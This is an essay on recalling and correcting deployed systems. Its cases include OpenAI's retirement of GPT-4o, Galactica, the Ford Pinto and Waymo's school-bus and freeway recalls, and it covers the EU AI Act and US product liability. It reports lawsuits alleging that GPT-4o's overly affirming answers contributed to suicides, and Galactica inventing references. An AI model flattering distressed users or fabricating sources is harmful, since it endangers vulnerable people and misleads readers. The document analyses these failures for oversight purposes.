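The best-documented case of reliance harm from a general AI model is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. One of them wrote that GPT-4o had helped with "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life" (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

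OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Software firms could still build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

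Removing GPT-4o deprived some users of a tool they relied on for work and others of a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X from the nine days around the first removal. About 13 per cent described dependence at work, such as a creative business built around the model's habits, and about 27 per cent described an attachment to it as a companion. Posts that complained of losing the choice of model also tended to use the language of rights. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equivalent replacement.

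These figures show why some people objected, but not how many were harmed or how badly. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, all using the protest's own hashtag, and Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. OpenAI's 0.1 per cent is no better a measure of harm. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people, and most users had no access to the model because they did not pay.

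The case for retiring GPT-4o is mainly about safety. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) records eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. These are allegations, but some experimental evidence suggests that newer models respond better to a crisis. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o and two later models. Empathy scores hardly differed, at 8.7 to 8.8 out of 10, but the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini. In a scenario about a child's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

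The same tests suggest that the replacement brought risks of its own. GPT-5-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on avoiding harmful advice, at 7.6 against 9.7 in a conversation about panic attacks. This evidence is limited because both researchers work for the company Keido Labs, a language model did the scoring, and GPT-5-mini is not GPT-5.2, which OpenAI offered as the main successor. Equal empathy scores also can't show that users imagined their loss, since someone who has worked with one collaborator for a year loses something even when an equally kind stranger takes over.

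Users had a strong case against the way OpenAI handled the withdrawal. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* reported that some saw the second removal as a broken promise, and that the date, a day before Valentine's Day, added to the hurt. OpenAI's two weeks' notice was short for someone who had used the model for emotional support for a year. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own substitutes. If those run on the old model, the withdrawal has moved some vulnerable people to systems that may have nobody watching for a crisis.

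OpenAI's announcement did not mention the lawsuits, so its reasoning is incomplete. If the company thought GPT-4o was dangerous, it should have explained why it restored the model in August and then left it in service for six months. If it thought the model was safe, it should have given the users who depended on it more explanation than a usage figure.

OpenAI was probably right to retire GPT-4o even though users were attached to it. Attachment grows with use, so if a company keeps a risky model for this reason, removing it later will be harder on users. A doctor who finds that a habit-forming drug is harming patients stops prescribing it to new patients and tapers the dose for the rest. OpenAI could have done the same by closing GPT-4o to new users in August 2025, announcing an end date then, and helping people transfer their work and find other support. It already does something similar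 for organisations under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which lets workplaces that depend on some older models keep them for a limited period while they adapt.

If withdrawing a system would harm people who rely on it, the company has a strong reason to withdraw it slowly and help them adjust, but only a weak reason to keep it forever. This harm is also a weaker excuse if the company encouraged the reliance. The users' distress still matters just as much, but the company should pay to reduce it.

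### A moral boundary for recall

The AI ethicist Alessio Tartaro has proposed a test for recalling AI systems that covers damage to values such as privacy and scientific honesty, as well as injuries. It borrows from driverless cars, whose makers specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car is meant to drive. A car might be designed for rain of up to 8 millimetres an hour. Tartaro argues that ethical principles can be used to define a "moral operational design domain" in the same way, and that a system operating outside that domain should face recall. The test is practical because it is easier to notice that a system in use is treating people unfairly than to build fairness into it.

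Tartaro developed the idea from the cases of Galactica, Midjourney and ChatGPT in Italy. Meta trained Galactica on 48 million examples of scientific content, yet it generated convincing fake references and wrote articles on subjects such as bears in space. Tartaro judged Galactica's output by the norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described. Nobody can check a claim against an invented source, so the output broke the norms of impartial evaluation and organised scepticism, as well as the basic requirement that scientific claims aim at truth.

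Meta and Midjourney acted under public pressure, which in Midjourney's case was about misinformation. OpenAI acted on an order from Italy's data protection authority, which followed a reported breach of user data. It restored ChatGPT in Italy after publishing a privacy policy, giving users ways to exercise their rights and stating its legal basis for using their data.

The proposal is useful for deciding which harms to look for, and it is meant to protect everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. It is much less useful for ranking breaches by severity, because it only distinguishes between systems that have crossed a boundary and systems that haven't. A system that invents one reference in ten thousand and a system that invents one in three have both crossed it. Taken literally, the rule would require the recall of almost every chatbot.

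Counting the broken norms doesn't show how serious a failure is either. An invented reference breaks three, while revealing a patient's HIV status to her employer may break only one but is plainly worse. Meta took Galactica down, Midjourney restricted its service, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT and brought it back. All three systems had crossed the boundary, so crossing it cannot explain why the remedies differed.

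One way to repair the boundary is to make it a number, like the limit on rain. For a research tool, it could be a maximum rate of invented references, with a warning just above that rate and withdrawal far above it. But whoever sets those numbers has to ask how bad the harm is, how often it occurs and what drawbacks each remedy has, which are the questions the boundary was supposed to replace. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* calls recall a last resort and recommends a threshold based on similar considerations, namely the risk, the impact of the recall and the feasibility of a correction. It also accepts that principles mean different things in different places, so a system might be recalled in one country but not in another.

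### What the law requires

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell the distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but it cannot wait for the investigation before correcting the suspected breach. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the choice of remedy to the provider, at least at first.

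Regulators can overrule that choice. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act must require a correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself. Article 82 allows an authority to demand measures even for a dangerous system that complies with the Act, so developers of compliant systems still have to watch for harm. For general-purpose models, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93.

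American sellers have more freedom. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law on defective products in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which is influential but does not bind courts by itself. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it acted unreasonably and either a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller had voluntarily undertaken one. Even when sellers have no duty to recall, they may have a duty to warn, and they remain liable for products that were defective when sold.

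The Institute reasoned that if makers had to recall older products every time they released a safer version, they would face enormous costs and might stop improving anything. It also considered regulators better placed than juries to judge whether a recall is worth its cost. This reasoning makes more sense for a ladder than for a hosted AI tool, which the developer can replace everywhere in an afternoon and supplies again with every answer. A court might well treat Tuesday's ranking as a new act of supply and never consider section 11.

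The rule can also discourage voluntary recalls, because a company that starts one becomes liable for any carelessness in carrying it out, and it could avoid that particular claim by doing nothing. Lawyers may therefore advise caution even when patients need the company to act quickly. The company still has a moral duty to act when the law doesn't require it to.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford's handling of the Pinto, a small car launched in 1970, is the standard warning about weighing lives against money. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle and could rupture when another car hit the Pinto from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to fix the problem because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that the changes would cost more than they were worth. The magazine estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death.

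The famous sums appear in a Ford memo that the magazine printed as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford estimated that a change to vehicles would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each:

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

The change would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million, while the benefit came to about $4 a vehicle. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. If Ford had valued a life at about $690,000 or more, the same calculation would have favoured the change.

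The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo's heading shows that it was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, whoever made them. Ford wrote it to argue against a standard proposed by the federal regulator. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not what Ford expected to pay bereaved families. Schwartz also noted that the regulator had recorded 27 deaths in Pinto rear-end fires, far fewer than the magazine's estimate.

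The correction does not clear Ford. Before the launch, the company crash-tested 11 cars, and eight suffered potentially catastrophic ruptures of the fuel tank. The three that survived had all been modified to protect the tank (Gioia, 2013, *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*). Ford sold the car without such protection. The memo is still a useful example of how a calculation can be correct and yet leave out who pays and who is burned. The triage example avoids one of the memo's difficulties by comparing injuries with injuries, but a hospital with a limited budget will eventually have to include money in the calculation too.

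### Why Gioia voted against a recall

Dennis Gioia, later a professor of management, became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973. He had joined the company as a critic of business who hoped to change it from within. He inherited about 100 active recall campaigns and was responsible for spotting new problems, though Ford's lawyers had banned the word "problem" in favour of "condition". He considered a fault a problem only if there were many reports of it or its cause was directly traceable.

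The Pinto had neither. A few reports arrived of cars burning after slow collisions. One came with photographs of a wreck in which several people had died, and he filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burned Pinto at a company depot and was so revolted that he put the case up for review. Everyone present, including him, voted against a recall, without knowing about the crash tests.

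When the tests became known inside Ford, Gioia's office reconsidered a recall. The staff compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot". Gioia again voted against a recall. He left Ford in 1975, and the company recalled the cars in 1978, after the regulator formally found them defective. He owned a Pinto throughout this period and sold it to his sister, which suggests that he did not see the danger.

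Gioia explains his votes with the psychological idea of a script, a learned pattern for what to notice and what to do next. He handled so many cases that he had to sort them automatically, and his script for recalls included no ethical question. He was recalling this years later, had a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, and repeats the mistaken story about the memo. But the criteria he describes would mislead anyone, because counting reports misses harm that is rare but severe, and requiring a traceable cause leaves a fault in place for as long as nobody investigates it.

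The comparison with rivals was a worse mistake, because by then his office had seen the test results. Whether other cars are nearly as dangerous matters to a buyer, but a company considering a recall should compare its car with the same car after the repair. AI developers can easily make the same mistake by answering a report of harm with a benchmark on which competing models score no better.

### When an employee should speak out

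The philosopher Richard De George used the Pinto to ask when engineers must take a safety concern to the public. He says they may do so if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board (passage reproduced in *DeGeorge's Conditions*). They are obliged to do so if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer (The Ethics Centre, *Corporate whistleblowing*) and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change. A closely related list from TU Delft adds that it should do so at reasonable cost.

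De George set a high bar for whistleblowing because it often ends careers, and he thought regulators should bear the main responsibility for correcting such dangers. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, reject that view, arguing that companies that wait for regulators let people die and that engineering standards lag behind new technology. The Pinto, for example, met the safety standards of its time.

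By De George's test, Gioia had no obligation to go public, since he had little documented evidence and had not gone beyond his department. That does not excuse his votes, because recommending a recall was his job and so required far less evidence and courage than calling a newspaper. De George's conditions suit slow harms better than fast ones. An engineer at the triage company who sees nurses overriding one ranking in five can't spend two months working up to the board while the tool ranks 100,000 patients a month. A company can make the test workable by giving each level a day or two to respond, after which the engineer may go directly to the regulator.

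### Who should decide, and when to decide in advance

Anyone on duty at the hospital or the triage company should be able to restrict or stop the tool for a day or two without asking permission. A small panel whose members are not responsible for the tool's sales should decide on any lasting withdrawal. The panel should include a doctor, a patients' representative and an engineer who can see all the test results, so that nobody votes without knowing them, as Gioia first did with the crash tests. The regulator should step in only if the company refuses to act.

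The panel should agree its thresholds before release. For the tool in the example, they might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient ranked non-urgent dies of a heart attack | Chest-pain patients bypass the tool from that day | Duty manager at the hospital |
| The error rate for any group doubles after an update | Rollback within 24 hours | Engineer on call at the triage company |
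| The repair will take over ten days, or misses its first deadline | Clinics leave as each becomes ready | Panel |
| More than eight extra serious harms a month per 100,000 patients | Immediate shutdown everywhere | Either company or the panel |

Fixed thresholds can be wrong, so a panel should be free to act before one is reached. If it wants to act later than a threshold requires, it should have to send the hospitals its reasons in writing. It also needs a rule for returning the tool to use. The people who repaired the tool will want it back in use, so someone else should check the evidence.

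Tartaro's guidance recommends that organisations name the people with authority over a recall, keep track of every copy in use and rehearse the recall. Organisations should carry out the rehearsal, not just mention it in a policy. The decision in the worked example depends most on the estimate of five harms from an abrupt switch, and a company can only guess at that number until some clinics have tried a morning without the tool.

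## Carrying out a correction and checking that it worked

Suppose the triage company's on-call engineer orders a rollback on Thursday. The order protects nobody until someone carries it out, and the correction can fail at several points before it reaches the emergency department.

### From containment to counting

The work starts with containment, which limits the harm while the fault still exists. The hospital sends chest-pain patients straight to a doctor. The company saves the logs and a copy of the faulty version before anyone changes the system, because its engineers will need both to find the cause. Once they have found it, the quickest fix is usually a rollback, but that also brings back the old version's faults, so they may still have to write a proper repair.

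The company should test both the repaired and the faulty versions on the notes that the tool misread. If the faulty version also passes, the test can't detect the fault, so passing it doesn't show that the repair worked. The company also needs to test the repaired version on a large set of ordinary notes, since a change that raises the priority of chest pain may lower that of asthma.

If containment is working, the company can install the repair at a few hospitals first. Both versions will then be in use for some days in the same season, so the company can compare their error rates directly. It must also confirm that the repair reached every copy, since a clinic may have locked its settings to an old version or been offline during the update. The company can check this from the version number in each hospital's logs.

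After the repair, the company keeps counting the same errors in the same way as before. People tend to skip this step because once the repair is done, they want to get back to other work.

### Restricting a model by user, function or access

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applies this kind of incident response to the most capable general models. It describes options between doing nothing and shutting the model down, for use when a model is found to be dangerous only after release. A developer can block particular users or admit only vetted ones, limit how often people use the model, filter its outputs, remove a function or forbid a use. In the worst case, the developer can withdraw the model altogether.

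"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" divides the work of correcting a released model into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. It advises developers to tell business customers in advance that access may be restricted, so that nobody builds a service that assumes permanent access. The framework covers only models whose developer controls access, which excludes open-weight models.

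Developers now use most of these tools. OpenAI filters out some cyberattacks, and it limited who could use GPT-6 Astra at first, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. Limiting access is easier at release than later, because nobody depends on the model yet. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 is a better test of the framework. The company cut off everyone because it could not single out foreign nationals. A developer can restrict a model precisely only if it has already built the means to do so.

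Restrictions need checking as much as repairs do. A banned user can open another account, and someone blocked by a filter can rephrase the request, so the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. A better measure is how often testers who imitate banned users still get what they ask for.

### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change. This works poorly for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan.

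Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining a triage tool each quarter on new notes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect the data, retrain the tool, test it and release it, including the results that the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release new versions without applying again, provided they follow the plan and achieve the required results.

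The main advantage of a plan is that the maker commits to a pass mark before it has a new version it wants to sell. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. It would have covered the weekend update only if it had listed a new version of the general model as a planned change, and a repair for an unexpected fault is hard to describe in advance.

American car makers don't need such approval from NHTSA because they certify their own vehicles, so a driverless-car company can change how its whole fleet drives without asking the agency first.

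### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this change interacted with the older feature to cause an error. A car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Testing either feature alone might not have revealed the error.

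Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The press found another, in which a car turned left around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

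Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service.

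Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, and listed 12 citations and no collisions. This was 41 days after the committee ordered the repair, far more than the five working days in NHTSA's 2021 letter to Tesla. Waymo already thought the behaviour urgent enough for a special release, so it would be hard to accept if Waymo argued that it knew about the behaviour in October but needed time to judge whether it was a safety defect.

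Waymo monitored well and repaired the software quickly, but the filing lists no containment measures. The cars kept driving near school buses while the company wrote and installed the fix, and they received citations until 14 November.

Waymo had little evidence from the road that its fix worked, though its refusal to pause looks more reasonable because the fix was complete by the time Topka wrote. If Austin's 19 incidents were spread evenly over the first 13 weeks of term, the district saw about 1.5 a week. At that rate, a week without incidents would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time, and two such weeks in a row about 5 per cent. Until it had a longer clean record, Waymo could have kept its driverless cars away from school buses at those hours and sent only cars with human safety drivers past them. The district reported five violations in November after software updates and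 another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

### A failure the software fix did not cover

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, is also studying the Austin incidents. Its preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different kind of failure.

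On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

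Waymo had repaired the software's tendency to keep driving to get out of a bus's way. According to this account, the car stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong answer. An engineer who counts only repeats of the original fault would leave this incident out, which would make the repair look more successful. The children at the bus stop faced the same danger whether the software or a person was at fault. Waymo should therefore count every illegal passing, whatever its cause, and then sort them by cause to decide what to repair next.

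### Why a majority of later incidents proves little

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the fix. The fix may have failed, but the fact that most of the incidents came after it is not enough to show that.

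Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the completed fix. The query began almost 51 weeks after the fix, and schools were open for perhaps 35 of those weeks. Suppose the cars illegally passed one bus in each school week before the fix, and the fix prevented three quarters of such incidents. There would then be eight incidents before the fix and about nine after it, even though the fix worked fairly well.

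Waymo may also have driven more in the later period. In *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Curry reports a total of 170 million autonomous miles and a steep rise over two years. The number of cars is less clear from the filings. Recalls covered 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system in December 2025 and 3,871 in June 2026, yet the query covers fewer than either. Reporting may also have changed, because a school district that has complained once will check its bus cameras more carefully.

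*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that NHTSA's document marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't settle whether the software fix worked. The post also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, or 1.7 a week. By the rule of three, 20 school weeks without a citation would suggest a rate below 0.15 a week, a fall of more than 90 per cent. However, the claim of no citations comes from Waymo itself, and citations depend on someone choosing to issue them.

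One possible explanation is that the November fix was incomplete and later changes did more to correct the problem. If so, Waymo was wrong when it first judged its fixes sufficient, even if the cars now behave well.

### Measuring a remedy by exposure

NHTSA needs to compare rates, so it must choose a measure of exposure. If a robotaxi company records 20 illegal passings in 10 million miles before a repair and six in 6 million miles after it, the rate per mile has halved.

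| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal passings | 20 | 6 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 6 million |
| Passings per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Stopped school buses met | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Passings per 1,000 buses met | 4 | 4 |

Incidents fell by 70 per cent, but the cars also drove less, and the rate per mile fell by half. The cars still pass buses, so the defect remains, and a company that said it had solved the problem would be wrong.

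Even the halving could be due to luck. If the repair had done nothing, the company would have expected 12 incidents in the later 6 million miles. The chance of a split of incidents between the earlier and later miles at least this favourable would be about 9 per cent. More driving would settle this. To be confident that the rate was below a tenth of its old level, or 0.2 per million miles, the company would need about 15 million miles without an incident.

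The last two rows of the table show how measuring failures per mile can be misleading. Suppose the cars met only 1,500 stopped school buses in the later period, instead of 5,000, because it included the summer holidays or because the company added night-time and freeway trips, on which cars seldom meet a school bus. They passed four in every thousand in both periods, so the repair achieved nothing. In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is the right measure of exposure for this fault.

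People judge ordinary vehicle recalls by their completion rate. This is reasonable for a part such as an airbag, because a newly installed one will almost certainly work. With driving software, updating every car is the easy part, and the update may not correct the fault. Waymo owns its cars and reached all of them, but a 100 per cent completion rate is very little evidence of whether children are safer.

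### What rate is acceptable afterwards

No repair will bring the rate of illegal passings to zero. One possible standard is the rate among human drivers. Waymo's Safety Board considered human rates before it decided on the recall, and five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin in January. If robotaxis pass buses less often than people do, replacing human drivers with robotaxis makes bus stops safer.

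But that comparison helps to decide whether robotaxis should be on the road at all. Using it to decide whether the company should repair them further is a mistake, and Ford's recall office made a similar one with the Pinto. Human drivers also break this law one at a time, while a single software release can introduce the same fault into 3,000 cars overnight.

The error rate that remains after a correction is acceptable when any further precaution would cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's cars illegally pass one school bus per million miles and that one pass in a thousand injures a child. That is one injury per billion miles. If human drivers would injure 100 more people than the cars do over the same distance, taking the cars off the road would cause about 100 injuries to prevent one, so the company should keep them running. Making each car wait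 until the bus's stop arm has folded away delays passengers by a few seconds, so the company should do that too.

Waymo often points to its overall record, saying that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If that is accurate, it is a strong argument against grounding the fleet, but it does not justify leaving a known defect unrepaired, because the company can make the repair and keep its good record.

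The record also averages over people who face different risks. The cars may leave children at bus stops better off overall, even with the defect, by making traffic safer on the rest of their journey. That would justify letting Waymo operate while it works on the problem, but the children would still have a claim to the safer car that Waymo could provide. The record is also weak evidence about rare events. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

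### Restricting the cars before a fix exists

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where such floods were likely. When it filed a recall on 6 May, it recorded this restriction as an interim remedy and was still developing the final one (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

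In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In its amended filing with NHTSA of 2 July, the company reported that it had begun installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

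Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars drove into a closure marked with cones a few days later. Rivers dates this event to 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered closed lanes on Route 101 on 5 November, which may be the same event.

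On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that a Waymo car had also tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The order applied only in California, but Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This was consistent, since its cars in Phoenix use the same software.

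On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning the closed lanes and the other following a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished the second repair on 6 November but was still working on the first, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

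| What the cars did | Recall | Vehicles | State of the correction at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed stopped school buses | 25E084, 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Fix installed, no restriction listed |
| Slowed but did not stop for floods | 26E026, 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving restricted, final fix in development |
| Entered freeway construction zones | 26E035, 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway driving restricted, fix not yet complete |
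| Entered closed freeway lanes | 26E086, 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving halted, fix in development |
| Moved off against police signals | Filed 19 November 2026 | Apparently also 4,488 | Fix installed |

It was right to restrict freeway driving first. Passengers who have to take city streets lose some time, but a road worker behind a line of cones has no protection from a car at freeway speed. The restriction carries some risk because cars also crash on city streets, but much weaker evidence is enough to justify it than to justify grounding the fleet.

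A restriction also cuts off evidence about how the software performs. Cars that are kept off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whether or not the software is fixed, so weeks without an incident don't show that the repair worked. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the June repair, and its amended filing includes no test results to justify that date.

It is also hard to tell how much the June repair achieved without knowing how far the cars drove. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May, and the later recall lists 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The rate per mile more than halved if the cars drove twice as far on freeways in the autumn, but hardly changed if they drove the same distance. The DMV didn't need to know which was true, because the cars were still driving into places where people were working and Waymo's latest update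 had just failed to stop them.

The DMV could act this quickly because it issues Waymo's operating permit. Austin's school district could only send a letter and issue $300 tickets.

California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV would do better to define "corrected" by how many closures the cars handle properly than by how many weeks pass. If the fleet met 1,000 lane closures a day in the autumn, eleven entries in 40 days would be about one in 3,600 closures. To show with confidence that a new version does better, Waymo would need about 11,000 closures without an entry. The full fleet would meet that many in 11 days, but a few test cars with safety drivers might need a year. Waymo will therefore have to rely partly on simulation and then return to freeways in stages, while reporting each entry and the number of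 closures met to the DMV.

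## Telling users, victims and authorities

While the triage company repairs its tool, somebody has to tell people about the fault. Sending everyone the same careful statement rarely works, because recipients have to do different things with it.

### Four audiences

Users need to protect themselves and the people they serve. The nurses need only be told to send every patient with chest pain to a doctor, whatever the ranking, and they need to hear this within the hour. An explanation of model versions would slow them down.

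The woman who waited three hours has no way of finding out that software moved her back in the queue. Somebody should tell her in person what went wrong, what it means for her treatment, who is keeping the records and how she can seek compensation. Other victims don't know that they were harmed. A man whom the tool ranked as non-urgent on Sunday may have gone home with an undiagnosed heart attack, so he needs medical advice first and an explanation afterwards.

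Authorities look for patterns across reports. One hospital's report proves little, but similar reports from hospitals that use different triage tools would suggest a fault in the general model those tools are built on. To spot such a pattern, a regulator needs every report to give the dates, version numbers, error counts and number of patients exposed in the same format.

Other developers who built on the same model need to know the technical cause, which is that the new version misreads terse notes. They don't need to know anything about the patients. The model firm should tell them, because only it knows who all its customers are.

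The parties should write a separate message for each of these groups, drawing on one shared record of the facts so that the messages don't contradict each other. A single notice would serve all of them badly. If the parties delay it until they know the technical cause, the nurses get it too late. If it includes the woman's medical details, the hospital can't send it to other developers, and if it leaves out the numbers, the regulator learns very little.

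### The duty to warn after a sale

American product law traditionally asked whether a seller had given adequate warnings at the time of sale. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which appeared in 1998, adds a duty to warn afterwards. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to do so if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. This can apply even if the product was not defective when the seller sold it. The section sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

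- The product carries a substantial risk of harm, and the seller knows this or ought to have found out.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the federal district court in New Hampshire applied these conditions to a golf car. In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell off the back of one at a racetrack and was seriously injured. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had written to the maker, Textron, asking it to put a warning on the back of its cars. A company lawyer asked for details but apparently did not pass the letter on. The car's only warning was on the dashboard, where a person riding on the back would not see it.

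Textron argued that the people at the racetrack already knew the danger. The court replied that what matters is what a reasonable seller would assume, not what a particular victim knew. It let the claim go to trial without deciding whether Textron was liable. It predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise such a duty, and cited courts in many other states that had done so.

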